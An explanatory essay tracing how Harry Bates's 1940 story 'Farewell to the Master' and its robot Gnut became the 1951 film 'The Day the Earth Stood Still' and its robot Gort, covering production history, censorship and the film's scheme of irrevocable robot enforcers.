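# From Gnut to Gort: how The Day the Earth Stood Still (1951) changed Harry Bates's robot

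## What was the robot in Harry Bates's 1940 story?

In Harry Bates's *Farewell to the Master*, an American science fiction story published in October 1940, everyone assumes that a giant robot named Gnut is the servant of Klaatu, a human-looking visitor. At the end, Gnut says that he is the master. Twentieth Century-Fox based its 1951 film *The Day the Earth Stood Still* on the story, keeping Klaatu's name but renaming the robot Gort. The film ends with Klaatu telling Earth that robots keep the peace among the planets and will destroy any aggressor.

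### Bates and *Astounding*

Bates (1900–1981) was an editor before he became known as a writer. In 1929 his employer, William Clayton, published thirteen pulps (cheap fiction magazines printed on rough paper), but his sheet of cover proofs had room for sixteen. In his foreword to Rogers's *A Requiem for Astounding* (1964), a fan's history of the magazine *Astounding*, Bates recalled that Clayton wanted to add a magazine of historical adventures called *Torchlights of History*. Bates dreaded having to find stories for it and talked him into science fiction instead. He had once bought a copy of the existing science fiction magazine, *Amazing Stories*, and thought it awful.

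Bates edited *Astounding* for 34 issues, from January 1930 to March 1933. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Astounding Science-Fiction* describes it as an action magazine in which science made the melodrama somewhat plausible. Its publisher, Clayton, then went bankrupt, and another publisher bought the title. By 1940 its editor was John W. Campbell, who was printing early work by Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov. Bates sold him *Farewell to the Master* as an outside contributor. Astounding Science-Fiction (1940) printed it over thirty pages of the October issue, and in 1964 Rogers considered it a recognized classic and easily the best thing Bates wrote.

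### The story

The main character is Cliff Sutherland, a freelance news photographer in a future Washington of air taxis and ray guns. Readers learn of the visitors' arrival from a recorded lecture in the Smithsonian's new Interplanetary Wing. One September afternoon an egg-shaped ship of greenish metal appeared in the grounds, though nobody saw it come down. Two days later a ramp slid out and Klaatu, a man of godlike looks, walked down it with the robot Gnut close behind. Klaatu raised his right arm as a sign of peace and introduced himself and Gnut. Then a man in a treetop a hundred yards away shot him dead. The killer, who was deranged, kept crying that the devil had come to kill everyone on Earth. Gnut turned a little towards the body, moved his head twice and stopped.

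When the story opens, he has stood in that position for three months. The government has buried Klaatu in a marble tomb in the Tidal Basin, a stretch of water near the museum, and has built the new wing around the ship and the robot because both were too heavy to move. Gnut is eight feet tall. Earth's own robots are crude and hinged, but Gnut has the body of a muscular man in green metal, with red eyes lit from within and a sullen, brooding look. Scientists feared that he might start up again deranged, so they ran huge currents through him, heated him, soaked him in acids for days and bombarded him with every ray they knew. Stillwell, the young man who recorded the lecture, assures visitors that Gnut cannot possibly still function.

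By comparing photographs from two successive days, Cliff discovers that Gnut has moved. In the second photograph, Gnut's foot covers a line on the floor that was visible beside it in the first.

That night Cliff hides in the locked museum with an infrared camera. Gnut crosses the floor, bends over him, studies him and walks away, then opens the ship with a series of sounds and goes inside. Some time after two in the morning, a mockingbird sings in the dark hall, though it is December, and drops dead. Gnut picks it up. Later a huge gorilla bursts out of the ship and wrecks all six robot attendants that answer visitors' questions. Gnut grapples with it and throws it back, but some inner weakness kills it. Gnut stands over the body with what Cliff can only call sadness, then carries it into the ship as a father might carry a sick child.

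On the second night Gnut goes to the table that holds the lecture equipment and reaches into a drawer. About two hours later Cliff hears the first words of the lecture from inside the ship. The voice stammers, which the recording never does, and a man screams. Stillwell stumbles out and tells Cliff that he was making the recording when he found himself in a box with Gnut above him. Then he dies as well. Gnut lays him gently by the wall and brings out the bodies of the gorilla, the bird and another Stillwell. Cliff runs for the door. The next day the real Stillwell reports in, alive and with no idea who the dead men are.

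About thirty-five officials and scientists question Cliff. He tells them that Gnut is potentially very dangerous but does not seem hostile, and that the robot never wastes a motion, as if working through a task. They seal Gnut in a block of clear plastic sixteen feet high. On the third night he heats his body until it glows cherry-red, the plastic softens, and he walks out through the metal doors. Ray projectors have no effect on him. A tank shell knocks him down, but he gets up, breaks the gun with one blow of his fist and lets the crew run. Then he pulls up the tree Cliff is broadcasting from and sets Cliff on his shoulders, which keeps the army from firing. He wades out to Klaatu's tomb, breaks it open, looks in for a long time, takes a small box of records and goes back to the ship. Cliff jumps aboard as the ramp closes.

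Inside, Gnut feeds the film of Klaatu's arrival into a machine, and a living Klaatu sits up in a box like a coffin. This second Klaatu explains what has been going on. Every body makes a characteristic sound, and Gnut has built an apparatus that reverses the relation and makes the body from the sound. The bird and the gorilla came from recordings of animals in a briefcase that a Smithsonian official had lost, and the two Stillwells from film in the drawer. All of them died within minutes because the recordings were slightly imperfect, and Klaatu is dying for the same reason. (Bates conceded in his foreword to Rogers's book that early science fiction had little to do with the science of scientists, and this machine is a fair specimen.)

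Cliff suggests that if Gnut had the equipment that made the recording, he could study its flaws and cancel them out. Gnut seizes him and, speaking English for the first time, orders him to fetch it. Klaatu asks Cliff to stay until the end, and dies. Cliff gets the equipment from the authorities and brings it to the ship, where Gnut hands him the second Klaatu's body. Cliff then asks Gnut to tell his master, the Klaatu yet to come, that the first death was an accident for which all Earth is sorry. Gnut replies that he has known it, but Cliff still presses him to promise. "You misunderstand," Gnut says. "I am the master." The ship then vanishes.

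### A visit without a message

Klaatu never says why he came. The first Klaatu speaks only to introduce himself and Gnut, and the second dies without answering Cliff's questions. Nobody warns Earth of anything. The story has no atomic weapons, no league of planets and no police except Washington's own. PulpFest's *Harry Bates, Pittsburgh's Own* (2020) is right that the story is "not a message piece".

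In Bates's story, the fear of punishment comes only from the humans. In his lecture, Stillwell asks museum visitors to behave respectfully because the strangers' civilization may send others and might retaliate. After the first night, a fellow newsman tells Cliff that people are being frightened with talk of revenge and invasion, which the newsman knows is crazy but sells news. Bates left out atomic energy, although it was a familiar subject in the magazine. The same October issue carried an item headed "Uranium Isn't Rare!", and in an editorial that Rubin (2011) quotes with some amusement in *Vacation in the Golden Age, Episode 16*, Campbell predicted that atomic fuel would power the first trip to the Moon.

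### How Bates prepares the last line

Almost everyone who speaks of Klaatu and Gnut wrongly takes Klaatu for the master. Stillwell's lecture has Gnut standing "a little behind his master". A museum guard tells Cliff that Gnut has not moved since the death of his master. The narrator, who stays close to Cliff throughout, also calls Klaatu the master, most strongly at the tomb, where Gnut pays his last respects to his "beautiful and adored master". The assumption is natural in a world where robots stand along a wall and answer questions. Cliff takes it for granted that Gnut is a machine made by men of some kind.

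The tomb scene is the cleverest of these. Cliff is sitting on Gnut's shoulders and wishes he could see the robot's face, so the reverence in that passage may be partly Cliff's. Gnut has a practical reason to be at the tomb, which is to collect the film he needs. He has acted like this from the start of the story. He takes no orders. He chooses to work at night, puts up with the acids and the rays, lets himself be walled in, and leaves when he has something to do. He alone opens the ship, and at the end he takes it away without a living Klaatu aboard.

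Gnut also shows restraint. He could have crushed Cliff on either of the first two nights, and he could have killed the tank crew, but he attacks no human being in the whole story. He still does harm. To get Klaatu back, he twice makes a living copy of a man who has done nothing to him, and at least one of these copies dies in terror. Gnut grieves over such results and handles the bodies gently, but he continues the experiments. He behaves like someone who has his own purpose and regrets the harm it causes.

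The second Klaatu comes nearest to giving the secret away. "Although unlike us, Gnut has great powers," he tells Cliff, grouping himself with the Earthman and apart from the robot. Near death, he regrets that he and Cliff have so much to ask each other, about Cliff's civilization and Gnut's. Cliff politely adds Klaatu's own, but Klaatu only repeats, "And Gnut's." This seems like a dying man's confusion until the last line of the story makes it sound like a correction. Klaatu never names a civilization of his own, and Bates leaves it uncertain whether he has one apart from the robot's.

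The narrator repeatedly calls Klaatu an "ambassador", which also suggests that he speaks for someone else. Nobody on Earth considers that he might have been speaking for Gnut, the robot standing behind him.

### What "I am the master" leaves open

Gnut's claim to be the master may mean only that he is master of this one Klaatu. He could own Klaatu, or command the expedition as a ship's master would. He could also be referring to the making of the new Klaatu, who will owe his existence to Gnut's apparatus, although as far as anyone knows the first Klaatu was not made that way, and Gnut does not speak as if his position were new. On the broadest reading, Gnut's kind rule Klaatu's kind, and the civilization that sent the ship is a civilization of robots in which men like Klaatu have some lesser place. The dying man's words "And Gnut's" favour this reading but do not settle it, because a human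 visitor might also speak of "Cliff's civilization" without meaning that Cliff ruled it.

Bates also doesn't say what gives Gnut the right to be master. He may rule because he is stronger, or by some law or agreement among his people, or because Klaatu's people once built machines like him and later came to depend on them. Bates gives no history of any of this and never confirms Cliff's belief that men made Gnut. He does briefly show how Gnut and Klaatu behave together. When the second Klaatu wakes, they talk for several minutes in their own language, and his face goes from surprise to wonder, with no sign of fear. When he tells Gnut that he is dying, the robot's metal features twist as if in pain. When Gnut starts pushing Cliff towards the door to fetch the equipment, Klaatu raises his hand and says gently that there is no hurry, and Cliff stays. If Gnut is the master, he gives way here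 to a dying man's wish, as an attached owner or a friend might. Rubin calls Klaatu the robot's "companion", which fits this behaviour better than "servant" would but leaves out Gnut's claim to be the master.

The ending reveals that Gnut is the master, but PulpFest goes a little too far in saying that it reveals why he is so intent on reviving Klaatu. His motive remains a guess, and affection is the most likely one. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Bates, Harry*, the twist demonstrates the pitfalls of interpreting nonhuman relationships in human terms. That describes Cliff's mistake well, but Gnut does not reject the human terms. He could have said that he and Klaatu have no masters, or that Earth has no word for their relationship. Instead he accepts Cliff's word, "master", and tells him that it applies to Gnut rather than Klaatu.

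Cliff never tells anyone the four words, so for the rest of his life everyone else on Earth goes on thinking Gnut is the servant.

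## How did the film-makers turn Gnut into Gort?

The producer who chose Bates's story liked its opening but did not use its ending. In 1949 Julian Blaustein, a staff producer at Twentieth Century-Fox, noticed how well science fiction magazines for adults were selling. According to John M. Miller's history of the production for the film channel TCM, Blaustein asked Maurice Hanline, an assistant story editor, to look for a story set on Earth, because a film about space travel would cost too much. The search covered more than 200 stories and novels before Hanline brought him *Farewell to the Master*, according to Scifist's review of the film, *The Day the Earth Stood Still*.

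Blaustein wanted to make a film about peace at a time when atomic war was widely feared. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly. In June 1950, while the film was still being planned, war broke out in Korea, and American troops were soon fighting a Soviet-backed army. Bates's story had no bomb in it, so the film-makers had to add one.

Steve Rubin (not the Rubin who reviewed the October 1940 issue of *Astounding*) later interviewed the film-makers for a retrospective in *Cinefantastique*, which MovieMags, an index of film magazines, lists under 1975. Blaustein told him that he was struck by how people react to what they do not know. Klaatu holds up "something that looks unfamiliar to them", he said, and they shoot him at once. Blaustein was remembering his own film, in which the object is a gift for the President that snaps open like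 a weapon. In Bates's story, Klaatu raises his arm in a sign of peace, and Bates mentions nothing in his hand.

The film also replaces Bates's killer, a deranged man who fires from a treetop and is solely to blame, with a nervous soldier who fires from a tank with the army all around him. Any frightened man with a gun might make the soldier's mistake, which suited Blaustein's theme much better. Flynn, in *The Day the Earth Stood Still (1951)*, a retrospective written fifty years later, says that Blaustein did not need to read beyond the killing to know he had found his film. The killing comes early in the story and the robot's claim to be master comes in its last line, so the twist probably had nothing to do with the sale.

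Street & Smith, the magazine's publisher, sold the screen rights for $1,000 without asking for Bates's approval and gave him half. Flynn reports that Bates still resented the fee years later. Neither Flynn nor TCM records what Bates thought of the film itself.

### The outline and the scripts

Darryl F. Zanuck, Fox's head of production, had a low opinion of the story. Blaustein showed him the magazines' sales figures, reminded him of the recent flying saucer sightings, and got permission to buy the story. Edmund H. North, who was under contract at the studio, was assigned the script. He began with a 35-page outline, which is now at the University of California, Los Angeles. The Online Archive of California's catalogue, *North (Edmund H.) Papers, 1934-1968*, lists the outline under Bates's title.

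Accounts of the outline's date conflict. According to TCM, North finished it by June 25, 1950, the day the Korean War began. According to Flynn, he started on July 7 and took four weeks, so he would have written all of it during the war. Either way, Zanuck had to decide in wartime, and Blaustein was afraid that he would drop a film with a message of peace. North remembered Zanuck saying, "To hell with it! Let's go ahead anyway." Another science fiction film, *Destination Moon*, was making a lot of money that summer, which may have helped.

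Blaustein and North wanted a short opening scene aboard Klaatu's ship, but Zanuck insisted that the film begin on Earth, from the point of view of ordinary people in Washington, and he got his way. Film audiences therefore first see the robot much as Bates's crowd does, when he comes out of a ship that nobody understands.

North's papers include a script dated January 9, 1951, and he delivered a revised final draft on February 21. By then the title had changed twice from that of Bates's story, "Farewell to the Master". Blaustein announced the film as *Journey to the World* in December 1950, and Fox's New York office then asked for *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, which refers to a demonstration of power that Klaatu gives halfway through. The idea of a master was gone from both the title and the script.

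### From master to policeman

The new name had a simple reason. Flynn says that Blaustein and North expected endless trouble over how to pronounce "Gnut".

Gort's new job came out of Blaustein's politics. According to Scifist, Blaustein believed that the United Nations, then only a few years old, should have more power to act as a world police force, and North wrote an interplanetary version of that force into the script. Flynn also sees the United Nations in the film's league of planets, and he compares the robots with the American forces in Korea, whose mission the US government called a "police action".

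The film makes Gort part of a police force, which needs other officers and someone to set it up. Gort therefore became one of a race of robots, and the film gives them makers and a purpose, which Bates had withheld. As far as the reader can tell, Gnut's authority concerns one robot and one man, whereas Gort's belongs to a public institution and Klaatu can explain it in a speech.

Neither TCM nor Flynn quotes North on why he dropped "I am the master", but his other changes suggest a likely reason. Bates's surprise works because Klaatu is dead for most of the story and Cliff, the reporter, keeps misreading the robot. North cut Cliff and made Klaatu the central character, who is alive for most of the film and gives the robot orders. The studio had considered Claude Rains and Spencer Tracy for Klaatu, but Blaustein cast Michael Rennie, a British actor few Americans knew, because he thought a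 familiar face would spoil the illusion of a man from another planet. If Gort had announced that he was the master, Klaatu would have looked like a liar or a dupe just when audiences needed to believe his warning.

### Gort's body

North changed the robot's job well before anyone changed his looks. In an essay for the website Centauri Dreams, Klaes quotes the description of Gort in North's February draft, from less than seven weeks before the main shooting began. Gort is ten feet tall and "the almost-perfect image of a man", with flesh of greenish metal and eyes that flash as though lit from inside. His muscular body is "covered only with a loincloth". Apart from being two feet taller, he looks like Gnut, and he matches the drawings in *Astounding*, which Flynn describes as showing a Roman god with bulging muscles.

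The art director Addison Hehr gave Gort a different body from Gnut's. Flynn says Hehr took the idea of "fluid metal" from Bates's description. He kept the smoothness and the human outline but left out the muscles, the loincloth and the face. Gort is silvery and seamless, and his head is a blank helmet with a visor. Scifist points out that this was new, since earlier film robots had mostly been clanking boxes or actors who looked entirely human. Linda Hall Library's *Gort* (2022) gives his height on screen as about eight feet, which would make him as tall as Gnut, though Klaes puts it at nine.

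The film-makers' most important change was to remove the robot's face. In Bates's story, Cliff spends three nights trying to read Gnut's expression and sees, or thinks he sees, sadness in it. Gort has no expression to read, and when his visor opens, he is about to fire. Any rage the audience senses in him has to come from Bernard Herrmann's score, which includes a cue called "Gort's Rage".

Lock Martin, a doorman at Grauman's Chinese Theater in Hollywood, played Gort. He was about seven feet seven inches tall and rather frail. The director, Robert Wise, recalled that the suit was heavy and that Martin could stay in it for only half an hour at a time. To hide the lacing, the crew made two suits of smooth latex, one that laced up the back for shots from the front and one that laced up the front for shots from behind. Gort carries two people in the film, but Martin could not lift either of them,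 so Wise cut away before each lift and used lightweight dummies.

Wise shot the main scenes between April 9 and late May 1951, on a budget of $960,000. Almost all the work took place at Fox's studio in Los Angeles, while a second crew filmed Washington with stand-ins. Wise and Blaustein still worried that Gort looked like a man in a rubber suit. They stopped worrying on August 15, when a preview audience in Inglewood, California, gasped as Gort first came into view.

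### What Gort does in the film

Klaatu's saucer lands on the Ellipse, a park south of the White House, and the army surrounds it. When a soldier shoots Klaatu in the shoulder, Gort walks out and opens his visor. A beam from inside destroys several rifles, a tank and two artillery pieces but leaves the soldiers unharmed. Klaatu calls an order in his own language, and Gort closes the visor and stands still.

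Gort stays there on guard while an ambulance takes Klaatu to hospital. Army engineers fail to move him, and metallurgists cannot mark him. Bates's robot is motionless too, but the film replaces the story's acids and rays with drills and blowtorches. Klaatu meanwhile asks to speak to all the world's leaders together and learns that they won't agree on a place to meet. He slips out of the hospital, calls himself Mr. Carpenter, and takes a room in a boarding house, where he makes friends with a war widow, Helen Benson, and her young son, Bobby. A famous scientist, Professor Barnhardt, offers to gather scientists from around the world, but he suggests that Klaatu first give them proof of his power.

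The evening after their meeting, Klaatu goes back to the ship and signals to Gort with a borrowed flashlight. Gort knocks out two sentries to let Klaatu in. The next day electricity fails all over the world for half an hour, except in places such as hospitals where people would die without it.

Bobby has followed Klaatu and seen the robot at work. Helen's boyfriend, Tom, realizes who the lodger is and tells the army. Soldiers have sealed Gort in a block of plastic, as officials sealed Gnut in Bates's story. On the way to Barnhardt's meeting, Klaatu teaches Helen a phrase to say to the robot if anything happens to him. Soldiers then shoot Klaatu dead. Gort breaks out and, as Washington State University's *The Day the Earth Stood Still* recounts, vaporizes two guards. He is advancing on Helen when she manages to say the phrase. He stops, carries her into the ship, fetches Klaatu's body from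 the cell where the army has put it, and revives him.

The film departs greatly from Bates when Gort kills the guards. Gnut attacks no human being, not even the tank crew that fires on him. Gort is just as careful in his first scene, but he kills the guards when Klaatu is dead and nobody is there to call him off.

North also dropped the bird, the gorilla and the copies of Stillwell, along with Gnut's mourning over them. Gort revives Klaatu without any experiments, by putting his body in a machine that works the first time.

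Flynn regrets that the film dropped Bates's ending, and he finds one hint of it in the scene where the robot revives the man. The hint is faint, because Gort goes for the body only after Helen has passed on Klaatu's message and may simply be following instructions, whereas Gnut begins his work on Klaatu without anyone telling him to.

| | Gnut (1940) | Gort (1951) |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Unknown; Cliff assumes that men built him | A league of planets built him as one of many police robots |
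| Speech | Talks with Klaatu in their language and, at the end, with Cliff in English | Never speaks; responds to words and light signals |
| Feeling | Seems to show sadness, tenderness and pain | Shows none |
| Initiative | Follows his own plan from the start | Acts alone when someone attacks Klaatu; otherwise waits |
| Weapons | None, apart from his strength and the heat of his body | A beam that can destroy a rifle, a tank or a man |
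| Relation to Klaatu | Says that he is the master, yet gives way to Klaatu's wish | Guards him and obeys him |
| Last act | Corrects Cliff and leaves, with Klaatu still to be remade | Leaves with the living Klaatu |

### The Breen Office and the Almighty Spirit

A Hollywood film could not play in theaters without approval from the Production Code Administration, the industry's own censor, known as the Breen Office after its head, Joseph Breen. In North's original version, Gort brought Klaatu back for good, and when Helen asked whether the robot had the power of life and death, the answer was yes, according to Scientific American's *Reel Life*. The Breen Office rejected this on the grounds that "only God can do that".

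TCM dates the dispute to when Fox submitted the screenplay, and Flynn places it on the set during production. North told Steve Rubin that he, Blaustein and Wise argued about it for a long time. They could not leave Klaatu dead, because he had to make the closing speech. They settled on what North called a "foolish compromise", in which Klaatu comes back to life only for a limited time. When Helen asks her question, he now answers no: "that is a power reserved to the Almighty Spirit."

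Bates had already limited his robot, but the limit was technical. Gnut fails only because of a faulty recording, and by the end he has the equipment he needs to correct it. Better equipment would not remove Gort's limit. The Breen Office's objection put a master over the robot, even though it was not aimed at Bates's last line, which was long gone from the script.

The line is also only half true as an answer to Helen. Gort may not have the power of life, but he has just killed two men in front of her. The censors' change brought the film closer to Bates in one way: in both the story and the film, the robot revives Klaatu only temporarily. Bates's Klaatu dies within minutes. According to the synopsis in TCM's *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, the film's Klaatu does not know how long he will live. He is still alive when he leaves Earth.

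The objection touched on a parallel that North had kept to himself. He had modelled Klaatu partly on Christ, and Klaatu's alias, Carpenter, refers to Christ's trade. Klaatu comes down from the sky with a message for everyone, lives among ordinary people, is killed by the authorities after a betrayal, rises again and returns to the heavens. North called this "my private little joke". He hoped that it would be subliminal and never discussed it with Blaustein, and Scifist reports that Wise did not think of it while making the film. Others have since found the parallel obvious. *Robert Wise's The Day the Earth Stood Still (Part II)* (Kozlovic, 2014) treats Klaatu as the Christ-figure of 1950s science fiction.

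Some of the material for North's private joke, the parallel between Klaatu and Christ, was already in Bates's story. Bates's Klaatu also comes from the sky, is killed, and lies in a tomb until Gnut breaks it open. North added the name, the betrayal and the woman who sees him alive again. He also had a robot raise Klaatu from the dead, a role that belongs to God in the Gospels. As far as anyone has reported, the Breen Office did not know about the joke, but it still objected to the resurrection, the scene where the joke was most likely to give offence.

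The compromise let North keep the scene he needed, in which Klaatu, alive for the time being, goes out to the scientists around the ship and explains Gort's purpose.

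## What power does the film give its robots, and could it keep the peace?

Moments before the film ends, Klaatu speaks to the scientists from the ship, with Gort beside him. In the speech, which IMDb prints in full, he says that the universe grows smaller every day and that other planets can no longer tolerate the threat of aggression "by any group, anywhere". He does not mention atomic weapons, because he has already explained that danger in private to Professor Barnhardt. *Robert Wise’s The Day the Earth Stood Still Part I* (Kozlovic, 2013) quotes Klaatu's prediction that one of Earth's nations will soon "apply atomic energy to spaceships". After that, Earth's wars could hurt its neighbours.

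Klaatu compares the robots with police. He tells the scientists that their ancestors made laws to govern themselves and "hired policemen to enforce them". Similarly, his planets have an organization for mutual protection and built a race of robots to patrol space in ships like his. "In matters of aggression," he says, "we have given them absolute power over us." Nobody can revoke this power. At the first sign of violence, the robots act automatically against the aggressor, and the penalty is "too terrible to risk". In return, the planets live without arms or armies. Klaatu doesn't call the arrangement perfect, but he says it works.

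Klaatu ends by telling Earth's people that they may run their own planet as they like, but if they threaten to extend their violence beyond Earth, it will become "a burned-out cinder". They can join the other planets and live in peace, or continue as they are and "face obliteration".

Klaatu calls this choice simple, but he leaves out a third option. Earth could refuse to join and keep fighting its own wars without taking them into space. He seems to allow this when he says Earth's government is no concern of his, but he seems to forbid it when he warns about Earth's "present course". A listener in 1951 could not have told from the speech whether the Korean War was already enough to make the robots act.

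### What each part of the scheme is for

The robots' power applies only to war, takes effect automatically and is permanent. Its narrow scope makes the scheme acceptable to the planets that join, because they give up war but keep control of everything else. Klaatu can therefore say that they lose only "the freedom to act irresponsibly".

Because the robots respond automatically, no planet can bribe them, plead with them or drag out a debate while its fleet is on the way.

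The planets can disarm because the robots' power over them is permanent. If a planet could dismiss the robots, it could do so just before attacking its neighbours. The neighbours would expect this and keep their own armies, so the scheme would achieve very little.

Klaatu's comparison with policemen fits the robots' limited scope but not the rest of their power. A town can dismiss its police, and a policeman who arrests a suspect has to hand him over to a court. The robots detect the offence, judge it and carry out the sentence, which can fall on a whole planet for what one group did. A reader commenting on Huggins's *The Day The Earth Still Stood* (2019) asks why such advanced people don't send robots after the individuals about to start a war. Gort could probably do this, since he spares the soldiers in his first scene.

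On January 4, 1954, Michael Rennie played Klaatu again in a one-hour radio adaptation for Lux Radio Theatre. Klaatu's speech is much shorter in this version. It omits the policemen, the organization of planets, the invitation for Earth to join, the "absolute power over us" and the statement that nobody can revoke it. Klaatu says only that his people have created robots to patrol the planets, that they will act automatically at the first sign of "treachery", and that nothing on Earth can stop them.

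The cuts in the radio version make the robots more like an occupying army. In the film, Klaatu's people live under the same threat as everyone else, which is his best argument that the threat is fair. On the radio, they only own the robots. "Treachery" is also an odd word to apply to Earth, which has made no promise it could break.

### Why take the decision away from people?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect a punishment that outweighs the gain. If one planet attacks another, destroying the attacker will not bring back the dead, and it will kill a great many people who had no say in the attack. A decent government might therefore hesitate to retaliate, and an aggressor who expected this might take the risk. A machine that never hesitates removes this usual weakness of deterrence, but it also removes the last chance for someone to notice that the attack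 was an accident or never happened.

Huggins compares Klaatu's policy with "massive retaliation", which the American Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced in 1954, three years after the film. Huggins points out that the American threat did not stop Soviet aggression, citing Hungary, where Soviet troops crushed an uprising in 1956. But that threat left the decision to a president, who had strong reasons not to start a nuclear war over Hungary, and the Soviet leaders knew it. The example shows why Klaatu's people might have wanted an automatic trigger, but it is weaker evidence that such a trigger would fail.

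Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) makes the better case against a robot police force. Booker, in *The Day the Earth Stood Still (1951, Director Robert Wise)*, observes that Kubrick's holocaust happens because people have handed their deadliest weapons over to machines, which Wise's film seems to suggest might be a good idea. In Kubrick's film, the Soviet Union has built a device that will wipe out life on Earth if anyone attacks, but has not yet announced it. A deranged American general orders an attack, and the two governments together cannot stop the last bomber or the device. A threat deters only those who have heard of it, and Klaatu's people have sent him to announce theirs. But they too have handed their deadliest weapons over to machines.

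### An illustration in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a planet would gain 10 from an act of aggression and lose 1,000 if the robots destroyed it. If the probability of punishment is *p*, the planet's expected loss is 1,000 × *p*, which is greater than 10 when *p* is above 0.01. Any probability over 1% is therefore enough to deter a planet that weighs expected gains against losses.

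If the robots have a 0.1% chance of destroying a planet by mistake in any one year, the chance of getting through that year without such a mistake is 99.9%. The chance of getting through 1,000 years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one such mistake.

Klaatu's assurance that the system works doesn't rule out a risk of this size. His people live to about 130, and if the chance of a mistake were 0.1% a year, 88% of them would live their whole lives without seeing one. He never says how long the robots have been on patrol.

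Deterrence also doesn't require near-certain punishment when the punishment is this severe. If a council could overrule the robots and let off nine aggressors in ten, the chance of punishment would still be 10%, ten times what deterrence requires. If it also caught nine false alarms in ten, the risk of a mistake over 1,000 years would fall from 63% to about 10%. On these figures, Klaatu's people accepted a much higher risk of a mistake in exchange for certainty they did not need.

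They might reply that some aggressors would put their gain above 10. A planet that put its gain at 500, perhaps because it thought it was doomed without a war, would attack unless the chance of punishment was above 50%, and the soft council would not stop it. This is a fair defence of a stricter council, but it supports an automatic trigger less, because people who feel doomed have often stopped calculating. The frightened soldier who first shoots Klaatu does not calculate at all, and no penalty would have stopped him.

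### Who decides what aggression is?

Klaatu talks as if anyone could recognize aggression on sight. When North Korean troops crossed into the South in June 1950, their government announced that the South had attacked first. A robot on patrol would have needed to know who was lying. It would also have needed a rule for deciding whether American troops, who came from overseas and said they were defending South Korea, were aggressors.

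Mind Matters' *Enforce the Law With No Bias?* (2022) makes this objection most forcefully. Its reviewer, Gary Varner, asks who decides what counts as irresponsible, and whether a robot can recognize self-defence or hold a court. He argues that a robot can only follow its program, so the real rulers are the programmers, or the politicians who instruct them. His claim about what robots can do is weaker, since Gort can tell a rifle from the man holding it. His claim about programmers is stronger, but the permanence of the robots' power changes it. If nobody can revoke that power, presumably nobody can rewrite the robots' orders either, so the programmers and their descendants have to live under the original definition of irresponsibility like everyone else.

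A definition that could change might be no safer. TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, summarizes Robert Sheckley's story "Watchbird", in which scientists build flying robots that stun people who are about to commit murder. The robots have learning circuits so they can identify murderers who do not give off the usual signals. They gradually extend their protection to every living thing and stop all fishing, slaughter and harvesting, and people starve.

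People also act on false alarms. Booker sees very little difference between Klaatu's warning and the reasoning behind the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. The United States said that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, but its inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. Iraq still existed, though, and the Americans could at least admit the error and leave.

### Is it freedom?

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on the film calls it supposedly liberal but argues that "submission to the rule of implacable, disinterested robots is an authoritarian proposal". The critic John Brosnan, whom Kozlovic quotes, wrote in 1978 that entrusting human rights to a machine or any superior force "smacks of totalitarianism". The two criticisms are not fully independent, because Brosnan's initials appear on the encyclopedia entry beside those of the encyclopedia's editor, Peter Nicholls.

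Kozlovic thinks Brosnan overstates his case. He replies that the planets chose their system deliberately and that it acts only against aggression. He also cites Phillip Gianos, a writer on politics in film, who sees Klaatu's answer as the one Thomas Hobbes gave in the seventeenth century. Hobbes argued that people who live in fear of each other should submit to a ruler strong enough to make them all keep the peace. His subjects cannot dismiss their ruler, just as the planets cannot dismiss their robots. But Hobbes meant a man or an assembly, who could hear an appeal or grant a pardon, and Klaatu mentions no one who could do either.

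The disagreement is largely about consent. John Locke argued in his *Two Treatises of Government* that anyone who tries to get another man into his absolute power without that man's consent puts himself into a state of war with him. Klaatu's people can meet this objection because they gave the robots power over themselves. Their grandchildren never agreed to this and have no way of taking the power back. Earth is in the worst position, because Klaatu asks for its consent under threat of destruction. He has a reasonable claim to stop Earth from attacking its neighbours, but a much weaker claim to make it join them.

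Mark Jancovich goes further in *Rational Fears* (1996). Booker reports that Jancovich calls the film an authoritarian work that defends "the scientific-technical rationality of the American state", a charge Booker finds excessive for 1951. According to Kozlovic, Jancovich also thinks the film calls on people to repress their individual feelings and desires. Kozlovic replies that Klaatu admires Lincoln and wants to repress only destructive aggression. Kozlovic is right about the feelings, since Klaatu is fond of Bobby and never suggests that anyone should feel less, but this doesn't show whether Klaatu's government is authoritarian.

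Klaatu also seems to contradict himself. Earlier in the film, a radio reporter in the crowd asks him whether he is scared, and he answers that he is fearful when he sees people "substituting fear for reason". He later offers them a peace that depends on fear. He could say that weighing a penalty against a gain, as in the arithmetic above, is a form of reasoning, and that he disliked the crowd's panic.

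*Using Paternal Awe to Stop the Arms Race* (2009), an essay in a psychoanalytic bulletin, gives a kinder account of the fear. It treats Klaatu and Gort as a small boy's idea of his father, wise and comforting when the boy is good and terrifying when he is not, and argues that such an image forces people to acquire a conscience. But children grow up and stop needing the threat, while the planets can never dismiss the robots, however peaceful they become. That makes it hard to answer Klaes's question of how any society could truly evolve under Klaatu's system.

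### The words that stop Gort

Klaatu tells Helen that he is afraid of what Gort might do if anything happened to him, and that the robot could destroy the Earth. He arranges for her to stop Gort by saying "Klaatu barada nikto". Miller (2020), in *KLAATU YOU (49)*, calls the phrase Gort's "kill switch". Shortly afterwards, Klaatu gives a speech describing a power that nobody can revoke. If Miller is right, both the speech and its threat are misleading.

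The film never translates "Klaatu barada nikto", and the studio never published a translation. North, who wrote the words, told Wise that he had made them up because they sounded good, but he told Steve Rubin that they meant "There's hope for Earth, if the scientists can be reached." Blaustein's widow thought that *barada* came from Baroda, a street that North passed on his way to work. In 1978 the magazine *Fantastic Films* offered "I die, repair me, do not retaliate", and *Scientific American* has a similar joking version in which Klaatu asks Gort not to destroy Earth just yet and to come and get him. These last two versions fit what Gort does next. He spares Helen, collects Klaatu's body and revives it, which he could not have done if the words had only switched him off.

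In a 2007 essay on technology and ethics in the film, the philosopher Aeon Skoble suggests that the phrase is part of a fail-safe for diplomatic missions. If an envoy is hurt through a misunderstanding, his robot might respond with deadly force when nobody wants it to, so the envoy has a way to call it off. This reading removes most of the contradiction, because stopping one robot on one occasion does not abolish the robots' authority, much as a governor's pardon does not repeal the law. Klaatu's order to Gort after the first shooting also fits this reading.

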